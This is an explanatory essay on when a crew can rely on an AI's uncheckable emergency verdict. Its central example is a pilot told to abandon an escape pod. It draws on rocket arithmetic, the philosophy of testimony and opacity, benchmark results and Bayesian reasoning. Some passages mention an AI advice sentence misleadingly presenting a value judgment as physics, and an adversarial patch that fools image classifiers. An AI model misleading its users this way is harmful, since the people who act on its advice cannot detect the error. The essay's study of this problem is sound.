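# Relying on an AI's calculations in an emergency when the crew cannot check them

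## The situation: an emergency, an AI and a figure nobody aboard can check

Crews of aircraft, ships and spacecraft routinely act on figures calculated by a computer. Usually somebody can check those figures before or after the crew acts on them, but an emergency may leave no chance to do so. The problem is harder when the computer runs an AI whose answer includes not just a figure but a conclusion that rules out something the crew wants to do. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the AI, and perhaps whether to let another person die because of its answer. Philosophers have studied parts of this problem as questions about testimony, expertise and computer simulation, while engineers and psychologists have studied other parts through accidents and experiments.

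In this invented example, a pilot is alone at the controls of a small spacecraft and out of contact with Earth. She has picked up an escape pod with an injured colleague inside. The pod and colleague have a combined mass of 500 kg. She asks the ship's AI whether the ship can still get home. The AI answers that the ship cannot return with the pod, so she must leave it behind. She has no second computer and nobody to ask. The AI's answer is a claimed constraint, meaning an AI's statement that circumstances make some action impossible or forbid it. (The plot of Tom Godwin's 1954 story "The Cold Equations" depends on a similar shortage of fuel.)

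### The arithmetic behind the verdict

The ship has a mass of 10,000 kg without propellant and carries 4,000 kg of propellant. Its engine expels exhaust at 3,000 m/s. The return requires changes in speed that add up to 1,000 m/s. The pilot needs to know whether the ship's delta-v, the total change in speed it can produce with the propellant it has, is at least 1,000 m/s.

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. At the start of the burn, with the pod aboard, the ship has a mass of 14,500 kg, and 1 kg of propellant adds 3,000/14,500, or about 0.21 m/s. By the end the ship is down to 10,500 kg and the same kilogram adds about 0.29 m/s. Summing these small gains over the whole burn produces a logarithm, and the result is the rocket equation:

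delta-v = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of the two masses matters, and the pod brings that ratio closer to 1 by adding the same 500 kg to both.

Without the pod: 3,000 × ln(14,000 / 10,000) = 3,000 × 0.3365 ≈ 1,009 m/s

With the pod: 3,000 × ln(14,500 / 10,500) = 3,000 × 0.3228 ≈ 968 m/s

On these figures, the AI is right. With the pod, the ship falls 32 m/s short, and without it the ship gets home with 9 m/s to spare. But both margins are very small. The table shows how far each quantity would have to differ from the AI's figure to change the outcome, with the other quantities held fixed and all values rounded.

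| Quantity | The AI's figure | The pod can come if the true value is | The ship fails even without the pod if the true value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass without propellant | 10,500 kg with the pod, 10,000 kg without | 10,111 kg or less | above 10,111 kg |
| Propellant | 4,000 kg | 4,154 kg or more | below 3,956 kg |
| Exhaust speed | 3,000 m/s | 3,098 m/s or more | below 2,972 m/s |
| Delta-v the return needs | 1,000 m/s | 968 m/s or less | above 1,009 m/s |

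The ship can take the pod if the pilot can throw out about 389 kg of anything, not only cargo. If the colleague and suit together have a mass of 100 kg, the pod's empty shell accounts for the other 400 kg. If the pilot can bring the colleague into the cabin and cast off the shell, the ship has about 1,001 m/s, which is just enough. The pilot may therefore have to leave the pod but not the colleague, though a frightened person could easily hear "the pod must be left" as "the colleague must be left."

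Finding about 154 kg more propellant, or about 3.85 percent of the load, would also reverse the verdict. It could be in a reserve tank that the AI left out of its calculation.

The propellant figure can also be too high, and the ship has much less margin for that error. Without the pod, it has only 44 kg more propellant than it needs. If the gauge reads a little over 1.1 percent too high, a pilot who follows the AI's advice will abandon her colleague and still fail to get home. Propellant is also hard to measure in space. A liquid in free fall floats around its tank instead of settling at the bottom, so the ship has to estimate what is left from pressures, temperatures and the record of earlier burns.

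Suppose the propellant figure were really 4,000 kg, give or take 100. The ship would not have enough to bring the pod anywhere in that range, and at the lower end it would not have enough to get home even without the pod. Perhaps surprisingly, this uncertainty still rules out taking the pod, but it also means that leaving the pod may not save the ship. A pilot who doubts the gauge therefore has no reason, so far, to think she can take the pod, but she does have a reason to look for mass to throw out whichever way she decides.

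### Four ways of being unable to check

The pilot may be unable to check the AI's answer even though anyone with a pocket calculator can do the sum above in a minute. "Unable to check" covers at least four different problems, which affect different parts of the answer.

The pilot may not have time to check the AI's calculation. She might know exactly how to repeat it and have every figure she needs, but still have to fire the engine before she could finish. In that case only the deadline prevents her from checking, and a slightly later deadline or a rougher calculation would make a check possible.

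She may lack the skill to check the figure. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a layman who has not done the inquiry that supports an expert's claim and is not competent to do it. The layman cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig cites his own "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" as a reason to think he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity, however long he tried. On a ship, the crew can also lose a skill when one person is hurt. *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, a page from Ejenta, a company that works with NASA on medical software, describes a medical emergency as harder still when the patient is the crew's own medical officer. A crew has the same problem when its navigator is in a pod.

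The pilot may have no access to the inputs. In this case she has the time and the mathematics to check the calculation, but the 4,000 kg propellant figure comes from sensors that only the AI reads, and she cannot open the tank and look. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a similar problem in science, where a layman cannot get the equipment needed to test a statement in astronomy or chemistry. If she repeats the calculation with the AI's propellant figure, she will confirm only that the AI worked out the logarithm correctly.

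The computation may also be too long for any human to follow. To find the 1,000 m/s figure, a computer has to trace possible routes home step by step through the gravity of moving bodies, compare the change in velocity each requires, and keep the route that requires the least. No crew could repeat that by hand, however well trained. Mathematicians met a similar problem with the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map without neighbouring regions matching. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more than a thousand configurations, which no human could do by hand in a reasonable time.

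These predicaments can occur together, and the pilot probably faces several of them. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, ten more minutes would not let her see inside the tank, and a second gauge would not help her understand the route. The predicaments also affect different figures. She can check the final sum, but she can't check the propellant reading because she lacks access, or how much propellant the route needs because the search is too large. So the crew may be unable to check the answer as a whole even though some of the figures in it are easy to check.

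### Depending on a source, and not seeing how it works

Two terms from philosophy describe the pilot's position more exactly.

A person is epistemically dependent when they believe something because they think another source has good reasons for it, without having those reasons themselves. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p, where A and B are people and p is a proposition. In the example, B is the pilot, A is the AI and p is the claim that the ship cannot return with the pod.

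The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. What B knows bears on A. It does not bear on p, at least not directly. The pilot may know that the AI's manufacturer tested it thoroughly and that it has never yet been wrong about fuel. All of that is about the AI, and none of it is about how much propellant is in the tank. Hardwig gives two reasons for keeping these apart. When B discovers that A has evidence, the case for p is no stronger than it was before, since the evidence existed already. And if B relies on A, who relies on C, the chain has to stop at someone who has evidence about the matter itself. On the ship it stops at a few sensors and at the model used to search for a route. (Some philosophers would reply that learning of A's reasons does give B evidence for p. Hardwig acknowledges the dispute and observes that B's reasons depend on A's in either case.)

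This kind of dependence need not involve great expertise. Hardwig gives the example of a service station attendant who checks his oil and tells him it is fine. Hardwig believes the attendant but would not call him an expert. The propellant reading is like the oil, a fact that anyone with access could confirm. The route is more like relativity, which takes expertise to check. The definition does not settle whether the pilot's belief is justified in either case.

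The other term is opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) defines in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A computation is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. The same program may therefore be opaque to the pilot but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and it may become clear to the pilot after a month with the manual. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person, given the kind of being they are, could not possibly know all the relevant steps. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because they involve too many operations, carried out too fast, for any person or group to go through in practice.

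A review of Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions another source of opacity besides speed, the lack of an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. This matters more for an AI than for an ordinary navigation program. The search for a route follows rules that a programmer wrote, and a patient engineer could inspect any one step of it. A language model that reads the result and phrases the advice uses a very large number of learned numerical weights, and nobody wrote a rule for turning a fuel shortage into the sentence "the pod must be left".

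Claus Beisbart points out that Humphreys's definition does not settle what counts as a relevant step, or what it takes to know one. If we describe the AI's work coarsely, it has three steps: read the tank, find the route that needs the least fuel, and apply the rocket equation. The pilot knows all three, so the computation is hardly opaque to her. If we describe it finely, as billions of additions, she knows almost none of them, but then it is doubtful that each addition matters. In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Beisbart considers a revised definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand, and finds that too narrow as well. He proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

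The dispute matters less to the pilot than it might, because both sides agree that a search for a route is hard to follow, unlike a single logarithm. Beisbart's idea of degrees is still useful, because the pilot may be able to follow part of the computation. She might understand why a heavier ship falls short, and roughly by how much, without being able to reproduce the search that produced the 1,000 m/s.

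There is also a limit to how much transparency could help the pilot. Beisbart separates two questions: whether a simulation's results follow from its inputs and assumptions, and whether those results are true of the real system. On the account he takes from Durán and Formanek, opacity concerns the first question. Even if the pilot could follow every step of the AI's work, and every step were correct, a wrong gauge reading would still mislead her.

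### A gauge and an adviser

People already rely on instruments whose workings they cannot explain. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long argued over whether a user must know what happens inside an instrument to know that its display is accurate. The ship's AI could be seen as only a more complicated gauge, in which case it would pose no new problem.

The comparison with a propellant gauge fails once the AI gives advice, because an adviser can leave out a relevant fact or choose a misleading word. A gauge can stick or drift, but it displays only one quantity in one unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* addresses what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word, given that speakers can lie, deceive, make mistakes or express themselves misleadingly. Error is the only one of these concerns that applies to a faulty gauge, but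 an AI that answers in sentences can also express itself misleadingly, even if it has nothing resembling an intention to deceive.

The AI's sentence, "The pod must be left", also gives the pilot more than a reading. It depends on a propellant figure and a route, and on the assumptions that she can throw nothing else out and that a return with no margin, or with a small chance of failure, is not worth attempting to save a colleague's life. The last assumption is a judgment rather than a calculation, but the pilot receives everything in one flat sentence that sounds as if it rests entirely on physics. A gauge reading 4,000 kg would have left those further judgments to her.

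Advice in words also has an advantage over a dial, because the pilot can ask the AI which masses it counted and which routes it compared. But the answers come from the same source as the original claim, so if she doubts that source, a fluent explanation should not reassure her much.

### How near the situation is

No crew has yet faced the pilot's choice, but some of its ingredients already exist.

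Space crews do lose contact with Earth. On April 6, 2026, four astronauts on NASA's Artemis II mission flew behind the Moon in their capsule, Orion, and the Moon blocked radio signals to and from Earth. According to *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, NASA's running log of the day, the agency had planned for a blackout from 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time, and the signal returned on schedule. NASA also reported that during the blackout Orion made its closest approach to the Moon, about 4,067 miles above the surface, and two minutes later reached its greatest distance from Earth, 252,756 miles. Four days later, as Orion descended through the atmosphere, hot plasma around the capsule interrupted communications again.

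Artemis II relied on established flight-control systems and was not a demonstration of AI taking command, according to *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an analysis article in Eurasia Review. The blackout behind the Moon was also milder than the pilot's. Mission control knew to the minute when it would begin and end, and the crew could settle anything foreseeable in advance. But the flight does illustrate that a crew can be out of reach of all help from the ground during one of the most critical phases of a mission, even with a better radio aboard the capsule.

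On the way to Mars, a link that works perfectly may still be too slow. A NASA analysis, *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, computes the one-way delay by dividing the distance by the speed of light. At 400 million km, close to the greatest distance between Earth and Mars, that comes to about 22 minutes. Published figures differ slightly. A Space.com report, *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions*, gives up to 45 minutes for the round trip, while Eurasia Review gives four to 24 minutes each way, or nearly 50 at most for a question and its answer. Chappell, Chai and Rucker (2023) point out in *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay* that the delay depends on the mission's trajectory. If the pilot were near Mars when it was far from Earth and had half an hour to decide, experts on Earth could check her figures properly, but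 their reply would arrive after she had acted.

An instruction from Earth might also be out of date when it arrives because, as Eurasia Review observes, the spacecraft may have spent fuel or changed its configuration while the message was travelling. Some craft can wait for a new instruction. A rover on Mars, for example, can stop driving. But a capsule that has begun its descent through an atmosphere cannot pause, and neither can a ship whose only opportunity to fire its engine is about to pass.

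AI systems have also begun to plan routes, though with more supervision than the pilot has. Eurasia Review describes how a generative AI on Earth proposed the waypoints for drives by NASA's Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers tested the plan in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover and its surroundings, before sending it to Mars. The people responsible for the rover had the time, skill, data and computers to check the AI's work, so their case has little in common with the pilot's beyond route planning.

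The closest match to an adviser aboard an isolated ship is the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a proof of concept that Google built with NASA and announced in August 2025. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes how the tool could help astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms when they are not in direct contact with doctors on Earth. The assistant supports a crew member who acts as medical officer and may not be a physician.

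NASA's team tested the assistant with a type of medical school exam in which examiners use a checklist to score how a candidate handles simulated patients. A human volunteer played the crew medical officer. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three cases, scored by an anaesthesiologist, an obstetrician-gynaecologist and an internist who is also an astronaut. The assistant scored 74 percent on flank pain, 80 percent on ear pain and 88 percent on an ankle injury. In an earlier round, two small open models that could run on the team's hardware scored 75 and 78.5 percent.

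The scores are for a whole consultation, which on the team's checklist included taking a history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication, so a score of 74 percent does not mean that the assistant got 74 diagnoses right out of 100. Three cases are also very few, and the models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current system would perform. Nelson and colleagues report in the abstract that the assistant scored lower on treatment recommendations than on diagnosis, and that it sometimes had difficulty with complex cases that called for more context. These findings matter more here than the overall scores, because a crew out of contact would have to carry out the treatment themselves, and a medical officer without a physician's training would be least able to notice a mistake in a complex case.

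The project has since advanced but has not been used on a mission. The software company Red Hat, which supplies part of the system, describes a version that runs without a connection to Earth, on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the International Space Station. Tarre (2026), in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, reported in late June 2026 that the tests were under way. A month earlier, Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*, still listed the assistant among NASA's proof-of-concept projects. Le also described a simulated mission in which AI guidance helped a crew carry out ultrasound examinations with less support from Earth. Udinmwen (2026), in *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions*, reported on an early-stage robot that takes spoken instructions and has an 85 percent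 success rate.

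## When it is reasonable to believe an answer one cannot check

A medical officer who treats a crewmate on an AI's advice is taking the AI's word, and so is the pilot if she leaves the pod. Hardwig argued that a belief formed this way can be rational even when the believer has none of the evidence for it. His argument was about human experts and needs some revision before it applies to an AI.

### Hardwig's argument

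As before, A is the source, B is the person who depends on it, and p is the claim. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. There is evidence for p, and A has it, because A has carried out the inquiry that p requires.
2. B has not carried out that inquiry, and may be unable to do it, judge it or even understand it.
3. B has good reasons to believe that A has carried it out.
4. Where a question needs sustained inquiry, and such inquiry works, a person who has done it is less likely to be mistaken than a person who has not.
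5. So B is rational to believe p, and would usually be less rational to make up their own mind.

Hardwig argues that if this conclusion were false, most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational, because the society knows far more than any one member could verify. People would also become less rational as their society learned more, which he thinks is paradoxical. This is a good argument that some deference must be rational, but it can't show that a particular case is. Whether the pilot's deference is rational depends on whether steps 1, 3 and 4 are true of her AI.

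The second half of the conclusion is harder to accept because it conflicts with Kant's advice to think for oneself. Hardwig calls that ideal romantic. A layman may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them. The layman may therefore have to drop an objection "even though it still seems good to him".

He allows that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly, but for a layman, who can't, evidence about the expert's motives is some of the best available. Deference also fails when the experts disagree or when the layman cannot find out who they are.

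Hardwig then asks whether B can know that p, which requires better reasons than rational belief does. His example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how a given number in it was obtained. He concludes that either people can know such things "vicariously" or only the community of researchers knows them. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that opaque AI undermines what doctors know in high-stakes cases, and the pilot's case is also high-stakes. She may therefore not know that the AI is right, but she can still be reasonable in believing it.

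### Whether a machine can take the expert's place

A computer probably does not have evidence or reasons in the sense that a physicist does. Step 1 can be restated as the claim that the AI has carried out a kind of computation that usually gives true answers. Hardwig's definition of an expert helps here because it depends on the inquiry the expert has done, not on whether the expert's opinions are true.

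Step 3 is harder to justify. If a human navigator told the pilot that the ship could not return, she would have good reason to think he had worked it out, because he trained for years and navigators who invent figures lose their jobs. A language model can produce the same sentence, "The pod must be left", whether or not any program has searched for a route. So the pilot needs reason to believe both that a sound search took place and that the sentence reports its result.

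Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks a crew loses more than this when an AI replaces its navigator. Her argument depends on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. A climber who relies on a rope may be disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her. On the view Koskinen defends, scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them to be honest and careful, and that kind of trust makes sense only towards someone who can answer for their conduct. Scientists may still use instruments they don't understand, provided that somebody else understands them and takes responsibility for them, just as we trust the engineers when we cross a bridge.

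Many AI systems break this arrangement because they are essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, even to their developers. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for such a system, so people who rely on it do so blindly.

One of her examples is a printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. It looks like a jumble of colours to a human, but image classifiers label a picture containing it as a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. It is still not entirely clear why the patch works. She also considers whether a scientist and an AI could count as a single extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for both. Some versions require the human to be able to monitor the machine, which is impossible if the machine is opaque. Others drop that requirement, so the human vouches for something they cannot oversee.

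Koskinen argues that the best account of why scientists may depend on each other does not apply to AI. She describes AI as highly useful and does not conclude that scientists should stop using it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Its inner workings are opaque, and on Koskinen's account nobody can vouch for all of them. Ortmann argues that nobody needs to, because whether it is reasonable to rely on an opaque system depends on whether researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context in question, and whether those researchers deserve trust. They don't need to understand how the system works inside.

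Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, also rejects Koskinen's conclusion. Zakharova takes the second of Hardwig's options and argues that AlphaFold's results can be scientific knowledge despite their opacity, if they are properly integrated into the scientific community's work. Duede (2022) argued earlier, in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new, which is hard to reconcile with Ortmann's view that AI poses no novel problem.

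In the pilot's case, Ortmann seems right about the propellant and the route, because these are matters of fact and engineers could have compared the AI's past figures with what ships actually used. Koskinen's worry applies more strongly to "the pod must be left", which assumes that a return with a small chance of success is not worth attempting. She points out that research involves trade-offs between values and risks, and that scientists trust their colleagues to make these acceptably. No comparison with past flights could show that an AI had made such a trade-off correctly, and the pilot has no colleague who made it and could defend it.

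A biologist who doubts a shape predicted by AlphaFold2 can also determine it by experiment before relying on it, whereas the pilot would learn of an error only after she had left her colleague behind. If the AI had overstated how far short the pod would make the ship fall, she might never learn of it.

### Computational reliabilism

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed the idea of relying on tested reliability as computational reliabilism. It builds on process reliabilism, an older theory that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike guessing. On Durán and Formanek's account, a belief that comes from a reliable computational process is justified even if nobody can follow the process.

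As Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, explain, the theory also asks for something the older one did not. Under process reliabilism, a person's belief can be justified without the person having any idea that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want the believer to be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they list four places to find them:

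- Verification and validation. Engineers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and they validate it by comparing its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis. They change the inputs and assumptions and see whether the answer survives. The verdict on the pod survives a change of 100 kg in the propellant figure. It does not survive the removal of 400 kg from the ship.
- The history of the program's successes and failures.
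- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of people who know the field.

All four leave the inside of the computation mostly unexamined, which makes the theory attractive but is also why Koskinen rejects it as a basis for trust in science. She agrees that the theory describes well how scientists use opaque AI, but objects that it does not distinguish trust from reliance and does not address responsibility.

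Schmidt and Blatt are more sympathetic to the theory and want to repair it. Their first complaint is that it attributes reliability to the computation alone, when a belief also depends on how a person interprets the output. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that the object is certainly a door, while somebody who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The novice's belief therefore comes from an unreliable process and the other person's from a reliable one, though both saw the same label. Similarly, an engineer would take "The pod must be left" as a statement about 500 kg, while a pilot who takes it to mean that her colleague must die may have formed a false belief from a correct computation.

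Their second complaint is that the theory doesn't specify how much reliability is enough. Being right more often than wrong is the minimum, and they argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. Being right 19 times in 20 is good enough for an AI that predicts when to change an air filter, but it is much less clear that the same rate is good enough when the decision is whether to abandon someone.

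An ordinary user still needs a way to obtain the four kinds of reason. Schmidt and Blatt discuss KIARA, a research project on a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's AI components, and a police officer who sends it into a suspected bomb laboratory cannot assess their work. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the most important resource for most users is certification by someone who can assess it.

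This is close to Ortmann's answer, and Hardwig had already described its structure, in which B can depend on a third person, C, who is in a position to say that A's reasons are good. Here the pilot is B and the certifier is C. A longer chain of this kind is not a weakness in itself, but the pilot's belief can be no better than the certifier's tests, which took place before the emergency.

### What a good record is a record of

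Suppose the AI has planned 300 routine trips and the ship arrived every time, but on each trip the ship carried 20 percent more propellant than it needed. A gauge that read 3 percent too high would never have prevented an arrival, so the perfect record doesn't rule out such an error. On the trip home without the pod, an error of a little over 1.1 percent would be fatal. The record alone is therefore not enough reason to believe the AI about the pod.

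The main objection to computational reliabilism in her case arises from the theory's own definition of reliability. A process counts as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant contexts, and an emergency may be a context in which nobody has ever tried the AI. A few drills would not establish that it is reliable in emergencies, because an AI that gave the wrong answer in 26 percent of them would still get through ten drills without a mistake about one time in twenty.

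The objection has limits, because the rocket equation still holds in an emergency and the route search involves the same planets. If the manufacturer had recorded the error in each propellant estimate, and not just whether the ship arrived, much of that record would still apply. The objection is most serious when the emergency has changed something the computation depends on. For instance, a collision might have damaged a sensor, or the crew might have attached a mass that the program was never meant to handle.

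*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI systems perform in emergencies. It tests language models in a simulated cockpit on 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting a failed engine in flight and dealing with an electrical fire. The tasks are drawn from the handbooks for two light aircraft, a single-engined Cessna and a twin-engined Piper. The model reads the instruments and sets the switches, while a pilot is assumed to be flying the aircraft. A run succeeds only if the model meets every condition the handbook requires at the end and breaks no safety rule along the way. Breaking a rule counts as a failure even if the model later corrects the mistake.

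Each of 12 models attempted each task three times. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of its runs, and the worst in 12.3 percent. GPT-5.6-sol solved 53.4 percent of the tasks, or 39 of the 73, in all three runs. If its chance of success had been 72.6 percent on every task, it would have solved about 38 percent of them in all three runs. So its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. On the 34 tasks it did not solve every time, it succeeded in about 41 percent of its runs.

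Yuan and colleagues gave the models neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a way to look up checklists, so each model had to rely on its own knowledge of aviation and feedback from the simulated cockpit. An assistant in a real cockpit would presumably have the handbook, so 72.6 percent is a poor estimate of how well a properly equipped one would do. In two thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals but missed some other required step, and GPT-5.6-sol broke no safety rule in 97.3 percent of its runs. The benchmark did not test whether a model can judge that a rescue is impossible.

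The distribution of the failures matters most to the pilot. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four of the models and found that several models gave the same reasons for departing from the handbook, which were sensible as general knowledge about aircraft but wrong for the aircraft in question. These shared mistakes were concentrated in four scenarios, which supplied 20 of the tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 percent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 percent on 20 others that the weakest models had found equally hard. Models that were better overall also had less of an advantage on the 20 tasks from these scenarios than on the others.

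An average can therefore hide a large difference in accuracy between questions that general knowledge can answer and questions about one particular machine. The pilot's question is partly of the second kind, because the answer depends on whether this ship has a reserve tank and whether this pod's shell comes off. A record of good answers about spacecraft in general would be weakest as evidence on those points.

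### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if the pilot accepts that the AI is a better judge than she is, she may still have reasons of her own to doubt its answer. On her way back from the airlock, she passed a reserve tank that holds 200 kg of propellant when full, and its pressure dial read well above zero. She does not know whether the AI counted that tank. About 154 kg more propellant than the AI's figure would be enough to bring the pod.

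On one view, she should ignore the dial. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this AI preemptionism: the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against the claim. The main argument for it, which he takes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, is that if a source is right more often than you are, any compromise between its view and yours will lower your accuracy.

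Suppose the AI is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions, the pilot's hunches are right on 70 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32 percent of questions, and the AI will be right in about 89 percent of those disagreements. The pilot will be right 95 percent of the time if she always follows the AI, but only 90 percent of the time if she follows her hunch in one disagreement out of five, chosen at random.

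But nobody defends choosing at random. If feasible and impossible rescues were equally common and the pilot gave her hunch only as much weight as it deserved, it would never outweigh the AI's answer, and she too would be right 95 percent of the time. The two rules give different advice only when the user's own reasons are strong or the authority did not have access to them.

Lange prefers the second rule, on which the AI's output is one more reason to be added to the user's own. He thinks familiar objections to preemption are worse for machines. Because an AI is usually right, its users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. It also shows no hesitation that might put them on guard, and a user who throws out their own reasons may get no others in exchange, only a verdict. In his version, the user should withhold or revisit deference in any of four cases:

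- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated error.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. In everyday use, then, Lange's rule is not far from preemption.

The dial falls under the fourth case, and the first may also apply because the margin is narrow. That does not mean the pilot should believe the pod can come, but she should next find out whether the AI's total includes the reserve tank. A preemptionist would have no reason to ask, and could lose the colleague because someone had left the tank off a list.

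The preemptionist can fairly reply that the pilot desperately wants a reason to disbelieve the AI, and people in that state find reasons easily. The dial might also show the pressure of the gas that pushes propellant out of the tank, which is a poor guide to how much propellant is left. Hardwig would add that the pilot is in no position to judge how much the dial matters.

He would be right about the route, where the AI is a better judge than the pilot and her feelings about orbits should count for nothing. Whether a tank is on a list is a much simpler question, closer to his example of the service station attendant and the oil. The AI has no special authority on what the pilot has seen for herself. She can reasonably accept its judgment in place of her own on the route and still weigh her evidence about the tank alongside its answer.

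### How much an "impossible" should count

Combining reasons requires some idea of how much weight each one deserves. For an AI's report that a rescue is impossible, Bayes' rule gives this weight from three rates: how often the AI reports this when it is true, how often it reports this when it is false, and how often rescues are impossible. All the rates below are invented.

Let the AI report 98 percent of true impossibilities, and let it wrongly report 5 percent of feasible rescues as impossible. Take 1,000 emergencies in which 90 percent of rescues are feasible. In the 100 where rescue is impossible, the AI says so 98 times. In the 900 where it is feasible, the AI wrongly says "impossible" 45 times. The pilots in these emergencies hear "impossible" 143 times, and it is true 98 times. As a formula:

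P(impossible, given the AI's report) = (0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.098 / 0.143 ≈ 69 percent

If only 50 percent of rescues are feasible, the same sum gives 0.49 / 0.515, or about 95 percent.

The same AI, with the same error rates, should be believed to very different degrees in the two cases. In the first, it gives the right answer in about 95 percent of emergencies, but nearly a third of its "impossible" verdicts are wrong, because feasible rescues are so common that even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong verdicts. This matters for the track-record argument because a pilot who relies on the AI's answer in place of her own reasons needs to know how often its "impossible" verdicts are right, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

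The same calculation can include the dial reading. If a reading that high is four times as likely when the rescue is feasible as when it is not, and the reading is unrelated to whether the AI makes a mistake, then the odds that the rescue is impossible fall to a quarter of what they were.

| Share of rescues that are feasible | Chance that the AI's "impossible" is right | The same chance after the pilot sees the dial |
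|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% |
| 20% | 99% | 95% |

In the first row, a single observation makes it more likely than not that the pod can come, while in the last row the observation hardly matters. These results hold only if the AI left the tank out of its calculation. If the AI had included it, its answer would already reflect the tank's contents, and using the dial to reduce the odds would count the same evidence twice.

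The pilot should estimate the share of feasible rescues from rescues like hers. If she knew before asking that the ship had almost no propellant to spare, few rescues of that kind are feasible when the pod adds 500 kg, so she should use a row near the bottom of the table. A row near the top applies if ships of this type normally carry ample reserves.

The rate of false alarms deserves at least as much suspicion, because a record from ordinary operation may understate it. If an emergency raised it from 5 to 15 percent, the chance that the AI is right when it reports a rescue impossible would fall from 69 percent to 42. The share of true impossibilities the AI catches matters much less here. If it caught only 80 percent of them, such a report would still be right 64 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate is also an average over easy and hard cases. An AI will rarely call a rescue impossible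 when the ship has twice the propellant it needs, so its false alarms are probably concentrated in close cases like this one, where the shortfall is 32 m/s in 1,000.

A pilot in an emergency won't know these numbers or have time to look for them. But she can still learn from the calculation that an answer of "impossible" deserves less belief when such rescues usually succeed, and more when she had independent reasons to expect it. What she should do given a 69 percent chance also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

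### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Better engineering cannot remove the problem by producing an AI that is never wrong, that people are right to trust, and that can do whatever a human can. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be all three at once. The result sounds alarming for anyone who relies on an AI, so its exact scope matters.

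The theorem concerns a system that may either answer a question or abstain by answering "don't know". The system counts as accurate if it never gives a false answer. A group of people trust it if they assume, on whatever grounds, that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. According to the theorem, a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning.

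The proof adapts Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof and computation. In its simplest version, the AI's task is to answer whether a program will eventually stop. Someone writes a program that queries the AI about itself. The program runs forever if the AI answers that it will stop, and stops at once if the AI gives any other answer.

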